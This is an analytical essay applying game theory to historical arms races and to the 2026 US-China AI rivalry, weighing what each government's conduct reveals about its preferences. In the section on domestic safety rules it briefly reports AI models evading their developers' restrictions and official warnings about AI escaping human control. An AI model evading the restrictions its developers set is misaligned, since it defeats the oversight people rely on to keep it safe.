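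The Australian groups also differed from one another, perhaps partly because of people's political sympathies. Halevy, Sagiv and colleagues found in *Perceiving intergroup conflict* that people saw the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as chicken, a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game (another name for the stag hunt), depending partly on how they viewed their own group and the other one. A person's choice of game is therefore also evidence of their attitude to the players.

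### Testing the perceptual dilemma in an experiment

In a second article under the same title, Plous (1987) tested whether restraint has different effects in the two dilemmas. Subjects played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. "Status Quo" matched the subject's choices, while "Disarmament Initiatives" cooperated unconditionally for a period before it began matching. Subjects facing Status Quo remained competitive in both games. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

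Bayes' rule suggests why. If a suspicious player races against an opponent who matches its moves, the opponent races back, just as an exploiter would. Unconditional cooperation is stronger evidence of stag hunt preferences. Suppose the player initially sees a 10% chance that the opponent has these preferences, and thinks such an opponent would cooperate in the face of racing half the time, while an exploiter would do so a fifth of the time as a lure. If the moves are independent, each cooperative move multiplies the odds of stag hunt preferences by 2.5. The probability reaches 63% after three cooperative moves and 81% after four, so it takes four to pass the usual threshold of two thirds. A shorter initiative would have failed, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that the player was an exploiter.

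In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) reconsidered which of the two dilemmas fit the superpowers' rivalry. The Cold War was over by then, and researchers also had a record of what each side had done when the other held back.

### Surveys of officials about AI

AI has no counterpart to the Senate survey. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) still listed a survey of American and Chinese AI experts as future work, and predicted that running it now would yield contradictory answers and no clear majority. The proposed questions cover which risks the experts believe in and how best to address them, but not how a lead compares with mutual restraint.

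Existing surveys of American policymakers cover neighbouring subjects:

- Lin and Ralston (2026) asked policymakers, think tank researchers and academics how threatening they found China, and which diplomatic signals might reassure them. This is close to asking about trust, but the survey was not about AI.
- *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which most local policymakers expected AI to create significant risks for society. They were least sure about international affairs, with 26% answering "don't know" on international conflict and 24% on the chance of a great power war. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.
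- HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of congressional aides favoured a mix of federal and state AI rules, a question that does not involve a rival.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is a survey of students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, and 80% of them thought AI would do more good than harm. In another write-up of the *Survey*, 60.7% said that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Some of these students may become officials, but they do not speak for the government now. Someone with either payoff ranking could also agree that safety needs cooperation.

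*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) instead collects public statements in which technical and policy leaders in both countries expressed concern about AI escaping human control. These statements are some evidence that the leaders think the danger is real, but not that they think it outweighs the benefit of a lead in AI.

A better survey would ask officials in each country to rate the four outcomes for their own side and then for the other, and to estimate the chance that the other side would hold back. If both groups ranked mutual restraint first but said the other side would rather be ahead, the AI race would look like a perceptual dilemma, though the same doubts about candour would apply.

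### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The Soviet Union was racing while its rival held back, the outcome that gives the racing side the temptation payoff, T.

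It is much less clear whether Soviet leaders knew this. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret biological programme.

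Alibek joined the programme in the mid-1970s, after the main decisions, and people who make a weapon have a motive to believe that the enemy makes it too. His account is therefore good evidence of what Biopreparat's staff told one another, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo thought.

The Soviet Union signed a ban and then cheated, which looks like strong evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, discovering a violation raised the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 94%, but that example assumed each government was sure the other was complying. Suppose a government with stag hunt preferences cheats 5% of the time if it is convinced its rival is complying and 80% of the time if it is not, while a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences cheats 80% of the time either way.

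| Chance that Soviet leaders believed the United States had stopped | Probability of a prisoner's dilemma after the cheating |
|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |

The programme's dangers did not stop it either. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. Soviet leaders either accepted such accidents in order to have the weapons or thought that they would be worse off without them.

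American restraint is weak evidence of stag hunt preferences. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and feared that American research would help poorer states acquire a cheap means of mass killing. On that view, the United States was better off without the weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them, so S was above P. Roussel and colleagues call a similar situation Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races.

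### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987. The United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime.

The United States could see that the Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing. American seismic stations could detect all but small explosions, and in July 1986 scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration mainly questioned what the pause meant. Officials said that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and could stop without much harm to its program. They also recalled that in 1961 it had abruptly ended an earlier moratorium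 with a large series of explosions. A government may be almost certain that its rival is holding back now and still doubt that the restraint will last. That doubt matters more if the government's own laboratories would lose staff and skills during a pause.

The administration also gave a reason unrelated to trust, which was that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons as long as it relied on them. An official who says this would keep testing even if the other side stopped for good, which rules out stag hunt preferences about testing. Since the administration refused a mutual ban that was on offer, its behavior suggests deadlock (P above R) more than a prisoner's dilemma. The stated reason is also more believable than a conciliatory one would have been, because it was unwelcome to many voters and allies.

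But this ranking covered only nuclear testing. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev seriously discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons. Reagan could want to keep testing for as long as the weapons existed and still prefer a world in which neither side had any. Other Americans ranked the testing outcomes differently. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, though the measure did not become law.

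A narrower pause had worked in 1963. President Kennedy announced in June that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and by August the two superpowers and Britain had signed a treaty against such tests. Each superpower gave up little, since it could still test underground, and it spared its own population radioactive fallout. Peace Magazine's *Riding the Nuclear Tiger* describes that year's friendly gestures as an "arms race in reverse", but also cites Khrushchev's removal in 1964 as a warning that a leader who reassures an enemy can look weak.

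Gorbachev's side was also divided. In the summer of 1985, around the time the moratorium began, Soviet weapons designers brought him a vast plan for a missile defence programme to match Reagan's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*. One of his advisers, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, had told him that the American system would not work before the end of the century, if at all. Anyone who believed Velikhov had less to fear from holding back alone, so a Soviet leader with the same preferences would have needed less trust in the United States to do so than the designers thought.

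### The reciprocal cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later Gorbachev announced very similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Neither side waited for a treaty or promised inspections.

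The Soviet Union therefore reciprocated, and evidently took the American announcement seriously enough to act within days. It is harder to establish whether each side believed the details of the other's pledges. The United States could not count Soviet warheads, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges on ground-based weapons. If they were right, only some of the promised cuts reflected restraint, and nobody could check the rest.

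The episode fits a stag hunt, but the stakes had changed. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so short-range American weapons in Europe would have landed on countries that were no longer enemies. After the failed coup in Moscow in August, Washington worried more about who controlled Soviet warheads than about matching them. If P − S, the added loss from holding back alone, falls from 2 to 0.2 in the usual stag hunt example, the trust threshold falls from 67% to 17%. A government with the same ranking as before would then hold back despite considerable mistrust, so the reductions are poor evidence of how either government had ranked the outcomes in, say, 1983.

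Politicians and historians disagree about why the Soviet Union became so ready to disarm. In 1992 Bush credited the American buildup, or "peace through strength". Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two former colleagues, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American might had intimidated them, and argues that US officials had listened to critics of the arms race. On Bush's account, Soviet leaders stopped racing because it had become too expensive, as a government in a prisoner's dilemma might, whereas the Soviet account implies that reassurance was possible earlier. Both accounts credit the people giving them with a success, so neither should count for much without records from the time.

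### The offer nobody made in 1950

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build a hydrogen bomb. They thought another country's test could probably be detected, and that the American atomic arsenal would be enough to respond to a violation. President Truman approved the bomb in January 1950 without making the offer. He asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he concluded there was no choice.

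Truman's question was about falling behind, so it is evidence that he ranked P above S, a ranking found in both games. The psychologist Morton Deutsch treats the episode as a prisoner's dilemma. He reports that American leaders believed the Soviets would have tested the weapon and exploited their advantage if they had been first, and he thinks the leaders were probably right. But this claim is about Soviet preferences and is not direct evidence of American ones.

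Deutsch also writes that the American decision led the Soviet Union to try to catch up. The decision may have hurried Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, but that work had already begun. Andrei Sakharov, later a famous dissident, had joined a Soviet group working on the bomb in 1948. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have seen an American decision to stop as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have gone ahead either way.

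The offer probably would have failed, as many readers conclude from this, but Sakharov's account is much less informative about why. If Stalin had suspected a trick, he would have raced because he did not trust the United States, which is compatible with stag hunt preferences. If he had seen weakness and pressed his advantage, he would have ranked T above R. Sakharov mentions both reactions because both would have led to the same decision, but the two games differ in whether T ranks above R.

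Sakharov was also a young physicist in 1950, not one of Stalin's political advisers. He knew from experience that the work had begun and that his superiors were serious about it, but he could make only an informed guess about how Stalin would have responded to an offer the United States never made. He published that guess four decades later, after long opposition to the Soviet system. The United States could also have made a more limited offer than stopping its own work. In 1952 the engineer Vannevar Bush urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement that neither side would conduct one. Each side could have detected a breach, so the agreement would have required less trust than Fermi and Rabi's pledge to stop development. The United States tested in November 1952, and Stalin died four months later. Sakharov's judgment of Stalin does not show how Stalin's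 successors would have responded.

### Different preferences and bad intelligence, similar races

Even a complete record of who built what would not settle such questions. Downs and colleagues examined nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war, and asked how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation could restrain races that arose from different preferences. They noted that imperfect information can lead to races even when governments' rankings would not otherwise produce them. Chicken (T > R > S > P) is a likely example. A government with this ranking gives way if it knows that its rival will race, but if each wrongly expects the other to give way, both race and get the outcome they like least.

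Poor intelligence can also push a stag hunt government into a race that its rival did not start. Suppose such a government has 80% trust, and its spies detect a racing rival 90% of the time but also raise a false alarm 30% of the time when the rival is holding back. One alarm lowers its trust to 57%, below the two-thirds threshold. Richard Cobden, a British politician whose work Downs and colleagues cite, complained in 1862 that exaggerated reports of French naval strength had repeatedly caused panics in Britain.

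The American "missile gap" is the best-known modern case. In the late 1950s, key American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack, according to the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, as recounted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Khrushchev had encouraged this belief by boasting about missiles he did not have. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead.

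That discovery is a test of American preferences, because it removed the fear that had justified the buildup. The Kennedy administration kept building, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Extending a lead after learning of it suggests that a government wants the lead. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the buildup, said in 1967 that the United States had planned for the forces the Soviets might build, and would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known their actual plans. He had an interest in blaming uncertainty, but he had also turned down air force requests for far more missiles. The satellites showed what the Soviet Union had in 1961, but not what it would have in 1965, so a frightened government could also have kept building.

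Even a rival's response to a purely defensive measure can mislead observers about its aims. In an example from Downs and colleagues, a defence makes each of the rival's weapons 10% less effective. The rival now needs about 10% more weapons to threaten each target, but it may also decide that some targets are no longer worth the expense. If it gives up 5% of its targets, it builds more weapons than before, and if it gives up 15%, it builds fewer. Its aims are the same in both cases, so an observer who reads a larger arsenal as hostility, or a smaller one as goodwill, mistakes sensitivity to cost for a difference in aims.

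## What does the American and Chinese record show so far?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had done anything with AI comparable to Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests. They had mostly adopted national plans, trade rules and domestic safety measures, which governments adopt for several reasons. Few of these measures forced either government to choose between seeking a lead and accepting mutual restraint.

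### The American plan to win

The White House set out the Trump administration's AI strategy in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In it, three senior officials write that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win. The plan proposes to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power plants, enforce export controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI.

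Few official documents come closer than the plan to ranking T first. But the officials compare winning only with losing, and never consider both countries slowing down. Nicholson's railway memorandum omits the same outcome. In a quotation at the front of the plan, Trump also gives a defensive reason for seeking dominance, saying that America's competitors are racing to exploit the technology. A government with stag hunt preferences but little trust in its rival could give the same reason.

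Deadlock fits the plan at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The officials expect AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, so they might see any delay as a loss, even if China delayed equally. They do mention "emerging and unforeseen risks", and they propose research on controlling AI systems and tests of whether the most advanced models threaten national security. But a government with any of the three rankings could want this work, since none of it requires slower development.

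It is also unclear what kind of lead the administration wants. The plan encourages American companies to release models that anyone in the world can download, and officials hope these models will become global standards. That policy fits poorly with a goal of keeping the best AI from China. A government that mainly wants its companies' products used everywhere could accept a joint cap on the largest training runs more easily than one that wants a decisive military advantage.

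Domestic politics explains some of the plan. Trump had promised to undo his predecessor's AI rules, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that technology executives backed him in return for minimal restrictions. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws. Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) reports that the administration justified this by the need to "win the AI race", but companies would prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones even without a foreign rival.

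A government with stag hunt preferences should slow down when it feels safely ahead. The online summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes America as the leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and proposes to turn this advantage into an enduring alliance. Officials who believed they were ahead planned to extend the lead, which is evidence against stag hunt preferences.

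How much it counts depends on whether they thought the lead was safe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, says Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued that losing AI to China would mean "it's all over", because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. In the usual stag hunt example, lowering S (the payoff from holding back while the other side races) from 1 to −10 raises the trust threshold from 67% to 93%. A government with Bessent's fears could therefore rank mutual restraint first and still keep racing, even with a large lead.

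### The Chinese plan to deploy

In its October 2025 recommendations for China's current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. It also called for the full rollout of "AI+", a policy for using AI throughout the economy.

Under its AI+ targets, the Chinese government wants adoption of AI agents and new intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), an American think tank concerned with technological competition. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

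These targets are weak evidence of how Beijing ranks the outcomes. China could put existing AI systems into factories and hospitals under a treaty that capped the largest training runs, so a government that wanted such a treaty would have no reason to give up AI+. If Beijing expects most of its gains to come from using AI, it may care less about developing the most advanced system first. In the RAND model, this would reduce the gain from speed and make a stag hunt more likely. But a government that sets a 90% target may be unwilling to delay better systems for safety, even without an American rival, which would suggest deadlock.

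Chip self-reliance fits all three rankings. A government needs chips that its rival cannot withhold whether it wants to lead or only fears falling behind. American export controls gave China a strong defensive reason to make its own chips, and Brookings notes that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain. But China had already set high targets for domestic chip production in 2015, seven years before the main American controls. Beijing may have wanted chip independence for industrial reasons, or to lead, even without a threat to its supply.

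Neither country's armed forces seem to be asking for restraint. SCSP finds little sign of a group favouring it in the Chinese military's public doctrine, which has made the use of AI a formal objective since 2019. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering American national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Each military could cite the other's AI programme to justify its own.

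### Is Beijing racing for general AI at all?

Many Americans assume that China is trying to build AGI as fast as it can. Thompson often hears that America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China will not. This argument depends on distrust of China. Someone who makes it has ranked P (both countries race) above S (only America slows down), but has not revealed whether they would slow down if China did.

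Several specialists doubt that China's leaders are aiming for AGI. Sheehan says Xi treats AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that political leaders have not adopted the American habit of judging every development by how close it brings AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different priorities both to government policy and to constraints on its industry. It puts the planned spending of four American technology companies at $650 billion in a single year, and says Chinese developers lack comparable access to computing power and capital.

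Others think the doubters are out of date. Thompson reports a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI and not yet in superintelligence.

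Both sides could be right, because most of the evidence for an AGI race concerns companies and most of the evidence against it concerns officials. A company's ambitions reveal little about how its government ranks AI outcomes. But Beijing has extensive powers over its AI companies and has let them pursue AGI, which is some evidence that it does not object. Washington's light regulation is similar evidence about the US government.

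Chinese officials may also be presenting a constraint as a choice. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a growing Chinese argument that large language models are not the best strategic path, which it calls self-serving. It leaves open whether China has focused on the physical economy by choice or because it has to. A country that would train much larger models if it had the chips is racing as fast as it can, even if it trails far behind.

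A slower pace would count as restraint only if Beijing had chosen it to reduce AI's dangers, but these specialists mostly attribute it to industrial priorities and shortages. If China's leaders doubt that AGI is near, they may see little to gain from winning a race to it and little to fear from losing control of it. Their conduct so far would then not show what they would do if they came to believe AGI was near.

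The dispute could still help test American preferences. If American officials became convinced that Beijing was not seeking AGI and would not start for several years, any who ranked mutual restraint first and raced only out of fear would have less reason to hurry, but those who wanted a lead would see a chance to secure it.

### Denying chips and selling them

The United States has both blocked and allowed sales of AI chips to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced chips, and a year later closed gaps in the ban. The Trump administration stopped sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

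*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington then cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or as many as 750,000 in total. Very few had arrived by July 2026, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

**Why deny chips?** Shortly before the 2022 ban, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He came close to ranking T first, though he did not compare a lead with a pause on both sides. The ban also suits a government with stag hunt preferences, because a rival with fewer chips is less dangerous if it cheats. That raises S, so the government needs less trust in its rival before it holds back. Amodei supports export controls and has also called for a coordinated slowdown, so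 the two positions are compatible.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to allow H20 sales to a deal over rare earth magnets. Neither reason requires any trust in China. A government that wants a lasting lead might prefer to sell if doing so weakens Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers.

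The RAND model shows how misleading chip sales can be. Suppose both countries are racing, and selling chips lowers America's chance of coming first by two percentage points. Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so this costs 0.16. Suppose the extra computing power also increases the shared cost of acceleration, c, by 5%. If the sale brings 0.25 in revenue and better trade relations, the three kinds of government decide as follows:

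| | c | Cost of a smaller lead | Cost of added danger | Total cost | Sells for 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.31 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Deadlock | −1 | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.11 | Yes |

The government that most wants mutual restraint is the only one that refuses to sell, because it fears what a faster race would bring. An observer who read sales as trust and bans as hostility would misjudge all three. Trust does not affect the decision, since both countries are already racing. If the sale brought 0.35, all three would sell, and if it brought 0.10, none would.

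The administration is also divided over chip sales abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the new rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), where officials see a high risk that chips will reach forbidden users. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify who is using them.

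The rule came out three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It may have been a deliberate signal to China, but it may also have been a response to a scandal at home. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay reflected concern for the trade truce. Many members of Congress want stricter controls than the administration does, so a future tightening might reveal their preferences rather than the president's.

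Beijing's decision to block 750,000 H200s is evidence that it ranks something above getting the most powerful AI as soon as possible, since a government with that priority would have good reason to take the chips. The most likely candidate is chip independence, because each H200 takes a sale from a Chinese chipmaker and Washington could cut off the supply again. Beijing may also have been bargaining for better terms, since looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

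The refusal is weak evidence of restraint. A government that plans to lead in AI in 2032 might accept slower progress in 2026 to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in Southeast Asia, as Megaspeed's customers did, so blocking imports limited their computing power less than it seems. If Beijing also stopped its companies from renting such chips, and gave the danger of AI as its reason, the evidence of restraint would be much stronger.

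Neither government has offered a deal in which the US relaxes its chip controls and China accepts inspected limits on training. According to Stan, the US trade representative said that chip controls did not come up at the May summit. Governments in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma could both gain from such a deal if inspectors could enforce it, while governments with deadlock payoffs would not want it. The absence of an offer is slight evidence for deadlock on both sides, but officials may have thought the limits impossible to verify.

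### Safety rules at home

Both governments paid more attention to AI's dangers in 2026. In the United States, Klare attributes the change to models that evaded their developers' restrictions, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to find flaws in software. An order of 2 June directed the National Security Agency to decide which models are advanced enough for government review before release. Developers submit these models voluntarily.

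On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed but called it only a start. At the same time, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

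According to Basu, the accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so binding rules remain possible.

China regulates AI companies more tightly, but mostly for other reasons. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees algorithm filings, security assessments, content rules and the labelling of synthetic media. SCSP argues that Chinese officials worry most about keeping the Party in control of information and society. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. The first he listed was hostile forces using fake videos to stir up unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology rather than slower development.

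Chinese officials also discuss the loss of human control. The regulator's latest safety framework covers it, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest such language in an outlet that authoritative, according to jacquesthibs, though the article did not call for a slowdown and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

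American measures are voluntary and aimed partly at the most advanced models, while China's are compulsory and aimed mainly at political content. Neither country's measures limit how fast companies may develop AI. Each government also acted without asking the other to do the same, so the measures show little about how either government would respond to a rival's restraint.

The year's incidents gave both governments new evidence of danger, and neither slowed down. That would count against stag hunt preferences if trust were fairly high. But at 30% trust, the government with stag hunt preferences in the RAND example would keep racing until its estimate of the shared cost rose from 3 to more than 6.7. Either government could therefore have become much more frightened of AI during 2026 without slowing down.

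The American audits may yet provide better evidence. The White House would show restraint if it supported a long delay after an auditor objected to a new model, even though the delay would shrink the American lead over China. The equivalent in China would be a regulator holding back a leading model because it might escape control, rather than because of what it might write about the Party.

### Who has asked for restraint?

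The record contains no public American offer to slow development if China does the same. Trump rejected limits before the September summit, and SCSP notes that neither government agreed there to slow anything down. Several executives had called for a slowdown that month, and Amodei proposed a coordinated one, but they did not speak for the US government. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the proposed slowdown as "fearmongering".

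The foreign ministry's reply is weaker evidence of deadlock than a refusal in negotiations would be, because the ministry was not turning down an official offer. It may also have expected bad terms. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. If an agreement left American chip controls in place, Chinese companies would have to slow down and still lack chips.

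China has made many proposals for governing AI internationally. In 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their risk. The initiative also asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive blocs and supply chain barriers. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China founded with other countries in 2026.

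These proposals would require little of China. They would not cap its training runs, and their language on supply chains is in effect a criticism of American chip controls. A sincere stag hunt government might propose them as a first step, but a government with either of the other rankings could propose them to win support in the developing world. The Union of Concerned Scientists is more favourable, arguing that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn and that American talk of a race hinders this. Sharing would be stronger evidence of a stag hunt ranking if it included something that China's lead in some field depended on.

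In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers something close to a stag hunt reading. Xiao identifies a "profound deficit of trust" as the main obstacle and suggests starting with technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. These steps could reduce misunderstandings, but an exploiter could take them all without giving up much. Xiao does not speak for the Chinese government either.

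### Why the side that is behind is easy to disbelieve

The country that is behind would probably call for restraint under any ranking, but how little its call reveals depends on the kind of pause it wants. Suppose the leader has a 75% chance of developing AGI first if both countries race. A "catch-up pause" would let the other country draw level, while a "freeze" would stop both where they are and preserve the 75% to 25% odds. With the RAND payoffs, each government's gain from replacing the race with a pause depends on c:

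| | c = 3 | c = 1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country behind, catch-up pause | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Country behind, freeze | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Leader, catch-up pause | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Leader, freeze | 3 | 1 | −1 |

When neither rival is ahead, these values of c produce a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. The country behind gains from a catch-up pause in every column, even if it sees no danger in AI, so its request for one is almost no evidence that it fears AI. The leader gains from one only if it puts the danger at 3. An American offer to let China catch up under inspected limits would therefore be strong evidence that the United States fears AI, though hardly any American politician could make that offer and stay in office.

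Support for a freeze from either country is moderately informative, because only a government that sees no danger would lose by it. But a freeze that kept chip controls in force might worsen China's odds. If those odds fell from 25% to 10%, a Chinese government with c = 1 would lose 0.2 by agreeing, while one with c = 3 would still gain 1.8. So Beijing could reject such an offer without having deadlock preferences.

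China is behind in computing power and the most advanced models, so its calls for cooperation are weaker evidence that it prefers cooperation. The same is true of American calls for cooperation in areas where China leads. The White House admits that American energy capacity has stagnated while China has built out its grid, and Brookings puts China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. An American proposal to limit AI-controlled robots, or the power that countries devote to data centres, would partly be a request for time to catch up.

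### Tests that neither government has faced

The table compares the two records with the seven tests that could tell the games apart.

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The rival verifiably holds back | Not faced | Not faced |
| A better view of the rival, while the rival sees no more than before | Barely begun: overseas data centres must identify users | No known case |
| An offer of restraint if the rival reciprocates | None known | None known |
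| A secure lead | Ahead and still racing, but unsure how long the lead will last | Not faced in frontier AI |
| A chance to cheat unnoticed | No agreed limit to break | No agreed limit to break |
| New evidence of danger | Voluntary reviews and audits, no slowdown | Official warnings and guidance, no slowdown |
| Private deliberations about a rival that has stopped | None known | None known |

The most important gap is in the first row. Chinese companies have trained with fewer chips than American ones, but no inspector has confirmed a Chinese decision to hold back, and American officials have no reason to read a shortage as restraint. The American accord does not count as confirmed restraint either, since it leaves companies free to build larger models and gives China no way to check their compliance. So far, each government has had to decide how to respond to a rival it could reasonably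 believe was racing.

A temporary halt would be enough for a fair version of this test. One government could suspend training runs above a stated size for three months and let the other's experts inspect its largest data centres. The United States would risk part of its lead by going first, and China would risk falling further behind, so the first move would itself reveal something about the country that made it.

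The November chip rule may provide a smaller test sooner. If data centres in Malaysia or Singapore identify their Chinese users accurately, Washington will know more about who is using American chips there, while Beijing will learn nothing new about American laboratories. If the records suggested that Chinese companies were training far less than American officials had feared, a frightened government would have some reason to relax, but the records would not cover data centres inside China or show what anyone was training.
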